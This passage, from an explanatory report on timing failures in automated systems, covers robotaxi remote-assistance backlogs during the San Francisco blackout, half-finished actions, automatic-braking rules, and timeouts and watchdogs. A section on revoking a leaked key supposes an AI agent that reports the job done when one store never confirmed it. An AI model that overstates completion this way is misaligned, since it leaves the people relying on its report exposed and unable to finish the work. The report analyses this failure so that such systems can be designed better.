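| Perception | Missing or misreading a change, or relying on an outdated state | 9.0% | Late detection, or missed detection |
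| Deliberation | Generating a response for so long that the chance to act passes | 19.0% | Hesitation |
| Action | Acting when the task requires waiting, or waiting when a needed action is possible | 13.0% | Sometimes hesitation |
| Incomplete trial | Running out of time or stopping early, with no more specific cause | 20.6% | Often hesitation |

The action category concerns whether to act at all, so a low share in that category would not mean that a model carries out its actions fully. The category also includes acting too early, which is not one of the three failures. "Incomplete trial" refers to a task left unfinished, not to incomplete action.

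The deliberation category is narrower than hesitation because the judge could not use it for a delay caused only by a slow server, and classed those runs as incomplete trials. The cause of the delay makes no difference to the person in danger, and both cases count as hesitation if the model had recognised what it had to respond to. Slow responses caused between 19% and 40% of the failures, depending on how many incomplete trials were due to a slow server. The fix does depend on the cause, because shorter reasoning won't help if the server is overloaded.

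A model can also miss a change when it has plenty of time to act. In one web task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to stop bookings for cancelled cruises, and it correctly closed two departures. An update then reopened one of them. The model received the new screen 6 s later, waited 10 s and moved on, leaving the cancelled cruise open for booking. It never recognised the change, so a faster model with the same fault would also have failed.

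Speed alone was not enough elsewhere in the benchmark either. Jev 1.13, a model that picks from a list of possible actions, took 0.47 s per decision but succeeded in 20% of its attempts at the web tasks. In the three models with a fixed level of reasoning, thinking for too long caused 0.7% of failures, while misjudging whether to act caused 26.1%. At the games, people had a 72% success rate, compared with 31.7% for the best model, and acted every 0.87 s on average. Several robot designs try to get both speed and judgement by running a fast controller beneath a slower model.

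## Waiting for a person to confirm

A system can also run out of time while it waits for a person to approve an action. This is still hesitation, but faster hardware or a better planner would not shorten it, because the system has already recognised the situation and has a workable action ready.

Robotaxi companies use such checks, which they call remote assistance. When a car's software has low confidence about how to proceed, it sends a question to a worker in an office, who looks at the car's camera views and replies with information or advice. The software still controls the steering and brakes.

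### When asking is worth the delay

Asking makes sense if the errors it prevents would do more harm than the wait:

$$(p_{\text{car}} - p_{\text{person}}) \times H > c \times w$$

Here $p_{\text{car}}$ is the chance of a wrong choice without the person's answer, $p_{\text{person}}$ is the chance of a wrong choice with it, $H$ is the harm of a wrong choice, $c$ is the harm from each minute of waiting, and $w$ is the expected wait in minutes.

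Suppose a car has stopped at a junction and isn't sure that it may cross. The car would choose wrongly once in 1,000 times and a remote worker once in 10,000, so asking the worker lowers the chance of error by 0.0009. If a wrong crossing does as much harm, on average, as blocking a lane for 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, it is worth waiting up to 0.0009 × 6,000 = 5.4 minutes for an answer, and 30 s is well within that limit. But if an ambulance is stuck behind the car and each minute of waiting does ten times as much harm, the limit drops to 32 s.

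The wait also depends on how many other cars are waiting for confirmation. A company that tests the check on a few cars will measure a short wait, because its workers are mostly idle, and may conclude that requesting confirmation is always worthwhile.

### When many cars ask at once

Suppose 20 operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each asking about once every 50 minutes, sends 20 requests a minute on average. If the cars ask independently of one another, 20 operators look like more than enough, because more than 40 requests will arrive in only about one minute out of every 39,000, or once every four weeks.

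When a power cut knocks out the traffic lights, the cars send 60 requests a minute. The operators can answer only 40, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 300/40 = 7.5 minutes, well over the 5.4 minutes for which asking was worthwhile. If the lights come back on and requests return to 20 a minute, the operators need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

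The load only tripled, which no designer would call extreme. But all the cars became uncertain at the same time and for the same reason, so the calculation, which assumed independent requests, no longer applied.

The example overstates the backlog because a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again. In a fleet of 1,000, the backlog would level off with about 333 cars stopped and waiting. But the example also leaves out some delays, because stopped cars block streets, which makes scenes harder to judge and may cause other cars to ask for help. If each answer takes 45 s instead of 30 s and 60 requests keep arriving each minute, 500 requests are waiting after 15 minutes, and a new request waits almost 19 minutes.

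### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, where every driver stops and then crosses in turn. In some cases, a car also sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it should go, and waited for the answer.

The times below come from four sources. Waymo (2026) is a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) also presents the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The other two are Smart Cities Dive (2025) and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

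| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First dark signals; Waymo's cars cross them for some hours without notable trouble |
| 1:09 pm | Start of the major outage, according to the utility, PG&E |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation, finds a Waymo blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stationary Waymo then blocks; it arrives 40 minutes late |
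| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo's hotline about a car blocking a fire unit on Grant Avenue; a dispatcher is still on hold at 5:53 |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's co-CEO about the same street |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about stuck cars |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's co-CEO tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

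In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, Waymo blamed a concentrated spike in requests, which created a backlog and slowed its answers. It also said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the CPUC's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

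Some of the 1,593 long stops happened away from dark signals. Waymo says that some were due to congestion, other drivers' behaviour or ordinary traffic, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, the cars would have crossed more than four such signals for each long stop. So the driving rule mostly worked, but the confirmation step failed often enough to matter.

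The cars' typical wait is still unknown, because a two-minute threshold doesn't distinguish a wait of three minutes from one of 40. At a hearing of city supervisors in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had per car, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Blasting News (2026), an Italian outlet, reports a total of about 70 remote workers in the United States and the Philippines but gives no source for the figure. It also reports a communication delay of at most a quarter of a second. If so, the cars waited mainly because of the queue for workers.

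### What the waiting did to emergency services

A car stopped at a dark traffic signal had limited time to wait because of the vehicles behind it. It had to keep out of the way of ambulances and fire engines, and delaying a crossing it could have made might put it in their way.

City records list 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymos blocked public transport in seven of the 42, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers this an undercount, because its staff put more urgent work ahead of writing reports.

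Dispatchers who wanted a car moved also had to wait for a person. Their 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo blamed the same surge for the slow hotline, which was the main way to report the harm the surge was causing.

The backlog can't explain every case. The car at the substation was in the way at 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before requests surged. The city's filing describes the car that held up the ambulance as disabled but doesn't explain why it had stopped. Given the time, a late confirmation is a likely cause of that stop, but no published record proves it.

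Some of the published counts also conflict. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 cars were in the area, so that figure is probably the number of stops. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars by hand, whereas the city documented at least four. In total, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

### What critics and regulators made of it

Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge". Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure entirely foreseeable, as Smart Cities Dive reports. He told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. That fits Waymo's account fairly well, since Waymo also traces the problem to how it handled its cars' requests. Koopman has the better case on foreseeability. Waymo says that the confirmation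 checks dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages, so it knew that outages produced requests. Its hotline had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response until the mayor sent a text.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objects to the cars waiting in live traffic lanes. He argues that a car that does this where a human driver wouldn't should arguably not count as level 4, the industry's term for a car that needs no driver to take over. He also speculates that poor sorting of requests made the delays worse. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and in such a jam the order of the answers matters, because answering the last car in a row frees no car until the first one moves.

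Tesla (2026), a competitor, told the CPUC that its cars had completed every ride that day. Tesla's cars in San Francisco had human drivers on board, so this is little evidence about its software. But it illustrates that a driver in each car doesn't have to answer requests from other cars first.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup capacity for catastrophes, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. New rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles go some way towards this. They gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide an emergency phone line and a two-way voice link in each car (California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes both). These help a firefighter reach a person if enough people are there to answer. The CPUC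 has kept its proceeding open and does not appear to have published a finding on the blackout.

### One answer for a whole district

Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Staff can also now mark a region as being without power, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. In the invented queue, marking the region would prevent the backlog without extra operators if it cut requests from 60 to 35 a minute.

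This works because hundreds of cars needed confirmation of whether a signal was dark or merely hard to see, and one person can settle most of those cases for a whole district. But a regional mark doesn't show whether a police officer is directing traffic at the next junction, as officers were doing that evening. Treating such a junction as a four-way stop would be wrong.

There is little evidence yet on how well the changes work under stress. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymos were again involved in gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and that the mayor asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events. Crowds and closed streets differ from a power cut, so this doesn't show that the fix failed, but it does suggest that events other than blackouts can disrupt many cars at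 once. The fleet has also grown, from about 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout to over 4,000, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by Fast Company.

### When the machine acts if nobody answers

An automated car with a driver on board can ask the driver to take over, keep driving in the meantime, and stop without waiting for confirmation if nobody responds. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires this of automated lane-keeping systems, which may drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists.

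The car's request for the driver to take over is called a transition demand. The car must issue it as soon as it detects an unplanned problem, such as a missing lane marking, and must make the warning more insistent within 4 s. If the driver doesn't take over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 s after the demand began. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It should stop in a better place, such as a hard shoulder, if it can reach one safely, and otherwise in its lane.

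These rules come from the 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarises a later supplement on lane changes and terminology. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) summarises a British proposal, mainly about incident reports and wording, that was still under review in May 2026. Neither summary lists a change to the 10 s minimum.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in 10 s. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 9 s and 163 m, so the car stops about 19 s and 524 m after the first warning. If a fallen load lies 300 m ahead, the car reaches it before the 10 s are up. The regulation therefore requires the system to keep driving during the demand and, if a collision is imminent, to brake as hard as necessary or swerve where appropriate, without waiting for the driver. For a problem known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system has to issue the demand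 early enough to stop before getting there.

Ten seconds is the minimum time before the car stops waiting for the driver, not a measurement of how long drivers need. The regulation only requires the demand to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition. In the Tempe crash, the operator braked about 1.7 s after she looked up, but pressing a pedal after a collision requires much less understanding than taking over in moving traffic. A driver who has been watching a film may grab the wheel quickly without knowing which lanes are free. The regulation partly guards against this. The system must continually check that the driver is available, and if the driver responds to a demand only by taking hold of the wheel, it must confirm that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze, before handing over control.

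A Waymo at a dark signal stayed put for as long as the queue lasted if no one answered, while a lane-keeping car stops if its driver doesn't answer. Each lane-keeping car also asks its own driver, so a thousand simultaneous demands don't compete for the same 20 people. A robotaxi without a driver can't do that, but its designers could still decide beforehand what it should do when no answer comes.

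### The case for keeping the check, and a wrong answer at a school bus

Even after the blackout, there are reasons to have a person confirm some of the cars' decisions. In the invented example, the car at the junction made ten times as many wrong choices alone as it did with help, and in ordinary traffic waiting for help took 30 s. Real cars also misjudge situations that a person would find easy. School officials in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 cases in which Waymos broke the law around school buses, according to School Bus Fleet.

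One of the Austin cases has become the standard argument against confirmations. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo stopped on the morning of 12 January 2026 for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. Blasting News describes the incident less specifically, as a remote worker instructing a car to drive past a bus.

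The worker answered a factual question incorrectly, and the software decided to go based on that answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't explain why the worker got it wrong. The car had correctly stopped before the check led it to go. Without the check, however, it would have relied on software that Waymo had recalled a month earlier, in 3,067 vehicles, for errors around school buses.

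A better design might still ask a remote worker but give the answer less weight. Suppose the car's detector estimates a 90% chance that the bus signals are active, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After one "No", the chance that the signals are active is still about 16%, far too high to drive past boarding children. A second "No" from a worker who hasn't seen the first answer would lower it to about 0.4%, but getting that answer would take another 30 s on a quiet morning and much longer in a blackout. The car could also stay where it was, without needing an answer, until the bus folded in its stop arms.

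## Incomplete action

Even a response that starts in time can fail if the system carries out only part of it.

Suppose a building-control system has a rule to get everyone out when there is smoke. The full response is to sound a siren on all four floors until the building is empty and to unlock the fire doors. The system can fall short in four ways:

| Form | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Too little force | Sounds a siren that people can't hear over the machines |
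| Stopping too soon | Silences the siren after 20 s, when most people assume it was a test |
| Some of the steps | Sounds the siren but leaves the doors locked |
| Some of the people | Sounds the siren on three floors out of four |

A necessary part is missing in each of the last two rows, but only the locked doors make the siren useless to everyone. When the siren doesn't sound on one floor, everyone on the other three still gets out.

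Protecting some people but not others counts as incomplete action only if the system could have protected everyone. In 16 runs, Winfield's robot saved one of two others, but it probably had time to save only one, so those runs don't count as incomplete action.

### Telling a partial action from a late one

The result alone often can't show which failure occurred. A car that drives towards a standing person at 60 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s² needs 17.4 m to stop. It hits the person at 19 km/h if it starts braking at that distance but 10% too weakly, if it brakes at full strength from there but lets go 1.7 m before the person, or if it brakes fully to the end but starts 0.1 s late.

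An investigator can distinguish incomplete action from a late start by keeping the start time as it was and asking whether the full action would have prevented the harm. The action was incomplete in the cases of the weak brakes and the early release, because the full action would have prevented the harm, but it would not have done so in the case of the late start or the gradual slowdown at Tempe.

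The reverse test, which keeps the action the same but starts it earlier, is not useful for identifying incomplete action. Even weak braking stops a car if it begins early enough, so almost every weak action would count as late.

### How much braking is enough

Partial braking nearly always helps, because every metre of braking reduces the energy of the collision. The car that hit the person at 19 km/h had already lost 90% of its kinetic energy. A regulator who wants to require emergency braking must therefore decide how much braking is enough to comply.

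In the US, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks, covers automatic emergency braking (AEB). AEB applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has braked too little or not at all. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the government's online copy of the rule, defines AEB as braking "to avoid or mitigate the collision". The tests are stricter than this definition because the car must not touch the target, so a car that slows from 60 km/h to 5 km/h before contact fails.

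| Test | Speed of the tested car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h with the driver also braking | Day |
| Car ahead driving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h with the driver also braking | Day |
| Car ahead that brakes | 50 or 80 km/h, with and without the driver braking | Day |
| Adult walking across from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult running across from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
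| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the car's path | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

Outside these tests, the system must work at speeds up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 73 km/h for pedestrians. It must warn the driver when a malfunction or a dirty sensor leaves it unable to meet the standard. Two further tests check for false alarms at 80 km/h, one over a steel plate on the road and one between two parked cars. The car must not add 0.25 g or more of braking in either test (1 g is about 9.8 m/s²).

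In the standard's tests where "the driver also brakes", the brake pedal is pressed one second after the car's warning, with only enough force for 0.4 g. At 0.4 g, a car needs 98 m to stop from 100 km/h, a distance it would cover in 3.5 s at that speed. With the one-second delay included, the car has to make up for the driver's weak braking unless its warning comes at least 4.5 s before the collision.

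The standard deals with three of the four forms fairly well. Braking too weakly leads to contact, and so does releasing the brakes too soon, because a run with a stopped car ahead ends only when the tested car has stopped or hit it. A car that skips a step by braking without warning the driver also fails, unless adaptive cruise control is on and the car is behind another vehicle. The standard covers people less thoroughly. The child mannequin appears in only one test, in daylight, so a car that failed to detect children in the dark could pass every test. No test includes a cyclist.

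A failed test doesn't show which step went wrong. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the performance test does not evaluate when braking begins. The three cars that hit the person at 19 km/h would get the same result.

### The dispute over "no contact"

Carmakers had asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused both requests in November 2024. One car it had tested could already meet the requirements and cost less than the market average. NHTSA also cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, in which cars approached a stationary car at 70 km/h. The share of cars that avoided a collision in every run rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in the 2024 model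 year.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, objected that even NHTSA's best car had not avoided contact on every run of the hardest test. It also cited NHTSA's measurements on three vehicles, in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 s.

That variation can greatly affect the impact speed. At 40 km/h, a car that usually stops just short of the target would hit it at almost 19 km/h if it braked 0.15 s later than usual (again assuming 8 m/s²). An allowance of 10 km/h would cover a delay of only about 0.04 s, so carmakers would still have to make the car brake earlier to leave a margin, which would cause more false alarms. Two false-alarm tests in daylight seem a weak safeguard against that.

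By late 2026 NHTSA had moved closer to the carmakers' position. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, an NHTSA press release of 24 November 2026, reports that model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency wants to move the compliance date from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's reasoning that under the current date manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles.

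This is still a proposal, with 60 days for public comment, so the 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. The Alliance's lawsuit against the standard is also unresolved. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the Alliance filed it in January 2025 and the court put it on hold the next month.

The dispute is over a two-year delay to a stricter standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB), not over whether cars should brake for themselves. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, notes that 20 carmakers had fitted some form of AEB to at least 95% of their vehicles by the end of 2023. But NHTSA had expected the stricter standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, so the delay would lead to avoidable deaths and injuries if that estimate is right.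 Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary.

A "no contact" requirement is easy to check and hard to dispute, which suits a legal minimum. But it is a poor measure of how well a car protects people, because a collision at 5 km/h counts as the same failure as one at 50 km/h. Impact speed would be much more useful to a buyer or an engineer.

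### When half an action is worse than none

Some actions pass through a dangerous state on the way to a safe one. Suppose a car is stopped at the side of a narrow street and an ambulance would lose 30 s squeezing past it. The ambulance would lose no time if the car turned round and drove off, but it would lose 150 s finding another route if the car got stuck across the street. Starting the turn is therefore worthwhile only if the car has more than an 80% chance of finishing it.

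The same can happen with files. A security agent finds an infected file and moves it to a quarantine folder, but halts before it records the move. That night the backup program detects that a file is missing and restores it, which leaves two infected copies, one of them in a folder nobody knows to check.

Completing an action can also be wrong. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi stopped after hitting a woman, then made its prescribed pull-over manoeuvre while she was trapped underneath.

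### The Austin ambulance

At about 1:40 am on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire at a bar on West 6th Street in Austin, Texas. A bystander filmed a Waymo self-driving car sideways across the road as an ambulance approached with its lights flashing. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* reports that the car inched forward without clearing the way. The ambulance had to look for another route. KSAT's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026) reports that a police officer got into the car and drove it into a nearby parking garage within about a minute and a half of arriving.

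Waymo's explanation differs between outlets. The company told CBS News that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way and that an officer assisted. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* has a fuller version, in which the car was on its way to pick up a rider and began the U-turn because the road was blocked. When an ambulance appeared during the turn, the car "briefly yielded".

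If the car was turning to clear the way for the ambulance, its action was clearly incomplete, because it started the right manoeuvre but didn't finish it. If it was turning to find another route, it responded to the ambulance by yielding, and it did that fully. Yielding usually means stopping, which helps when a car is at the kerb but does harm when it is across both lanes. In the second case, the fault lies more with the rule than with how the car carried it out. The public record doesn't settle which explanation is right, because Waymo's account to officials is confidential.

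Robert Luckritz, chief of the county's emergency medical service, said "we don't believe it had any impact on patient outcomes". His view is plausible because the first responders arrived within 57 s and more than 20 units responded, but those figures don't show how long the blocked ambulance was delayed. If only one ambulance had been responding to one patient, the same half-finished turn could have greatly affected the patient's outcome.

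Police later told a city council committee that moving the car had taken a few minutes (Texas Public Radio, *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies*, 2026). Waymo said it would improve its emergency response procedures. Something similar had happened in Dallas after a fatal gas explosion, when a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews (DeLatte, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, 2026).

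The officer in Austin could finish the job because the car let him drive it. A transport safety advocate told KSAT that this option did not exist four years earlier. When a system may stop halfway through an action, someone else needs a quick way to complete or reverse it.

### A leaked key, revoked in two places out of three

Software engineers commonly guard against half-finished work with transactions, which group several steps so that either all of them take effect or none does. A database typically writes the intended changes to a log before it makes them, and adds a "commit" entry when the group is complete. If the machine crashes, the database reads the log when it restarts, finishes every group that has a commit entry and undoes the others. A quarantine tool that moved a file and recorded the move in one transaction would never leave the file moved but unrecorded.

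Transactions are less useful when the steps happen in different organisations, and for protective actions they can be harmful. Suppose a company keeps its customer records in a main database, a copy for reports and a backup store, each run by a different provider. A key (a secret string of characters) that gives access to all three has leaked. The company tells an agent to revoke it everywhere. The agent revokes it at the main database and the reporting copy, but its request to the backup store gets no reply.

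Two of the three steps are done, but the company has gained almost nothing because a thief can still read the same records in the backup store. The company's reporting program, which used the old key, has also stopped working.

An all-or-nothing transaction would undo the first two steps because of the missing reply, which would make the leaked key valid again. It could also delay those steps. In two-phase commit, the usual method for transactions across several systems, a coordinator asks every participant to prepare and sends the order to commit only after all have agreed. No provider would therefore revoke the key until the slowest one had answered.

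The agent should instead keep the two revocations and repair their side effects. Engineers call such a repair a compensating action, a new step that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. One example is cancelling a hotel room after the flight is cancelled. (A chain of steps that each have a compensating action is called a saga.) Here, the agent compensates for the broken reporting program by giving it a new key. Some steps have no compensating action. An email telling customers that their data is safe can't be unsent, so the agent should send it last.

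The agent can't tell whether its request to the backup store got lost or whether the store revoked the key and the reply got lost. Trying again is safe only if the step is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Revoke the key ending in 7F3A" is idempotent, but "Revoke the oldest key" isn't, because a second attempt would revoke somebody else's valid key. "Replace the current key with a new one" isn't either, since the second attempt would cancel the replacement. If the provider offers only commands that aren't idempotent, the agent can attach a unique number to the request, provided that the store remembers the number and ignores duplicates.

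Agents also stop when, for example, they reach a spending limit or crash. If an agent records each step before starting it and the result afterwards, a person or another agent can resume at the right place. If the last entry is "revoking at backup store" with no result, the successor knows that this step may not have finished, and can run it again if the step is repeatable.

### Checking that it worked

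A reply of "OK" may mean only that the provider has accepted the request to revoke the key. Some services continue to accept a revoked key for several minutes, until the change reaches all their servers. The agent should therefore try the leaked key in all three places and confirm that each rejects it. It should also try a valid key in each place, because a store that is offline rejects every key and may accept the leaked one again when it comes back online. These checks do not reveal a fourth place that was missing from the agent's list.

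The result can also be reversed after the check. In Realtime-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol closed the cancelled cruises, but an update then reopened one of them. The model already had the new screen and still missed the change, so fetching the latest state was not enough. Asking a specific question at the end, such as whether every cancelled departure is closed now, would probably have given the model a better chance of catching it.

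A false report of completion causes additional harm because it stops other people from finishing the work. Suppose the agent leaves one place open in 5% of incidents. If it reports the gap, an engineer closes it in 20 minutes, and the average extra exposure is 1 minute per incident. If it reports that all the work is done, the same gap stays open until an audit 30 days later, and the average extra exposure is 36 hours per incident.

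This can happen without any intent to deceive. An agent that sent three commands and received no error message may infer that all three succeeded, much as a brake controller may assume that an earlier command took effect. If the agent then reports "Key revoked", it is summarizing what it tried to do. A useful report would state that the main database and the reporting copy refused the old key at 14:05, that the backup store has not replied, and that the key may still work there.

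## Timeouts

A timeout is a fixed limit on how long a system can wait or compute before it takes a prearranged action. It is the simplest remedy for hesitation because it works the same way whether the system is switching between options, reasoning for too long or waiting for a person who never answers. A lane-keeping car uses a timeout when it gives its driver at least 10 s to respond and then stops by itself. The agent that revokes a leaked key also needs one so that it doesn't wait forever for the backup store.

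### Clock, start and expiry

For the warehouse vehicle, the clock should start when the vehicle detects the person and stop when the planner commits to an action, without restarting at each new calculation. Winfield's robot finished every calculation within half a second, so a one-second limit on each calculation would never have expired, even while the robot turned back and forth between the two other robots. A one-second limit running from detection until the robot settled on a target would have expired in time to save one of them.

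When the limit expires, the vehicle brakes, but the planner may still be running. If it finishes 0.1 s later with a plan to steer left, the vehicle shouldn't release the brakes to follow it, because the plan assumes a faster vehicle that is further from the person. The designer can have the vehicle discard late answers or check them again against its current position. (Lamport's limit on forced choices applies to the timer too, but it will almost never cause a noticeable delay.)

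The simplest timeout is a line in the planner's own code that checks the time after each step. It fails if the planner gets stuck inside a step, because the planner never reaches that line. Engineers guard against this with a watchdog timer, a separate counter that runs down to zero unless the planner keeps resetting it. If the planner freezes, the counter reaches zero and the watchdog triggers the prearranged action.

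A watchdog works only if it is independent of the program it watches. It needs its own clock, because a fault that stops the processor's clock would otherwise stop the countdown too. It also needs its own line to the brakes, because a frozen program can't pass on a command. The resets must depend on the planner's progress. If a background routine resets the counter every 0.1 s regardless of what the planner is doing, the watchdog can detect only a failure of that routine.

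Even an independent watchdog triggers only when the planner stops sending signals. A planner that changes its choice every half second keeps resetting the watchdog, so the vehicle still needs the longer limit on the time from detection to commitment. Many watchdogs also respond by restarting the computer. That is fine for a weather station, but if a vehicle's planner takes 20 s to restart, the watchdog has to apply the brakes first.

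### The longest permissible limit

The longest permissible limit follows from the time budget. If the timeout expires, the decision has taken the whole limit $L$, and the default action comes next. Detection, the limit, the default's lead and a margin $m$ for small delays in the clock and brakes must together fit into the budget $T$. The largest limit that fits is

$$L_{\max} = T - t_{\text{detect}} - t_{\text{default}} - m$$

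where $t_{\text{default}}$ is how long before the harm the default action has to begin.

For the warehouse vehicle, $T$ is 2 s and full braking must begin 1 s before the harm, so the deadline is at 1.0 s. Subtracting 0.4 s for detection and a 0.1 s margin leaves 0.5 s for deciding. If the planner uses the full 0.5 s, the vehicle brakes at 0.9 s and stops 0.2 m from the person. This timeout would have prevented the collision in the slow-decision run.

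A limit of 0.5 s is right only if detection takes 0.4 s. If detection takes 0.8 s, the same limit expires 0.3 s after the deadline. The vehicle can't determine when the first sign of danger appeared, but it can measure its distance to the person when the clock starts. If it is 2.4 m away and moving at 2 m/s, it has 1.2 s left, and subtracting 1 s for braking and 0.1 s for the margin leaves 0.1 s for the decision. At 1 m the result is negative, so the vehicle should skip the decision and brake at once.

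The time limit also depends on the default action. Braking at 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² is easier on the load, but it has to begin 1.25 s before the harm. This cuts the time for deciding from 0.5 s to 0.25 s, and braking at half strength leaves no time to decide.

The formula guarantees enough time for the default, but not for whatever the planner chooses. Suppose steering around the person has to begin 1.3 s before the harm. If the planner chooses to steer after 0.4 s, it decides before the timeout but 0.1 s too late to avoid the person. The vehicle should therefore check that a plan can still work before accepting it.

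Driving more slowly raises the limit far more than a faster sensor would. At 1 m/s, the vehicle takes 4 s to reach the person and can start braking as late as 0.5 s before then, so the longest permissible limit rises from 0.5 s to 3 s.

### Limits that are too short or too long

Suppose the vehicle detects a person 1,000 times. Its planner finishes within 0.2 s in 600 cases and within 0.5 s in 990, but in the other 10 it takes 2 s or more.

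| Limit | Planner decides | Default stops | What happens in the default cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 600 | 400 | stops 0.8 m short |
| 0.5 s | 990 | 10 | stops 0.2 m short |
| 0.8 s | 990 | 10 | hits at about 0.9 m/s |
| None | 990 | 0 | hits at 2 m/s in the other 10 |

The 0.2 s limit keeps the person safe but replaces 390 more decisions with emergency stops, including some where the planner would have slowed gently or steered around the person. Each hard stop can throw off the load, and managers who see hundreds of them may be tempted to switch the timeout off. The 0.8 s limit causes no more stops than the 0.5 s limit, so its added risk goes unnoticed until one of the ten slow cases involves a real person.

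Engineers can measure how long a planner usually takes and choose a limit that nearly always lets it finish, as long as the limit is below $L_{\max}$. If the planner usually needs more time than $L_{\max}$, no setting will fix the problem, and the vehicle needs a faster planner or a lower speed.

### A clock that was 3.5 seconds out

A timeout can also fail because its clock is wrong. *Multi-Agent Programming Contest 2019 FIT BUT Team solution* (Uhlir, Zboril and Vidensky, 2020) describes a contest in which simulated robots had to collect blocks on a grid, join them into set shapes and deliver them. At each step, the team's program worked out possible actions for every robot, while a watchdog in the program checked the time and could cut the calculation short. Each robot had simple plans of its own to fall back on, such as heading for the nearest delivery area. If time allowed, it waited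 for a better plan from its group.

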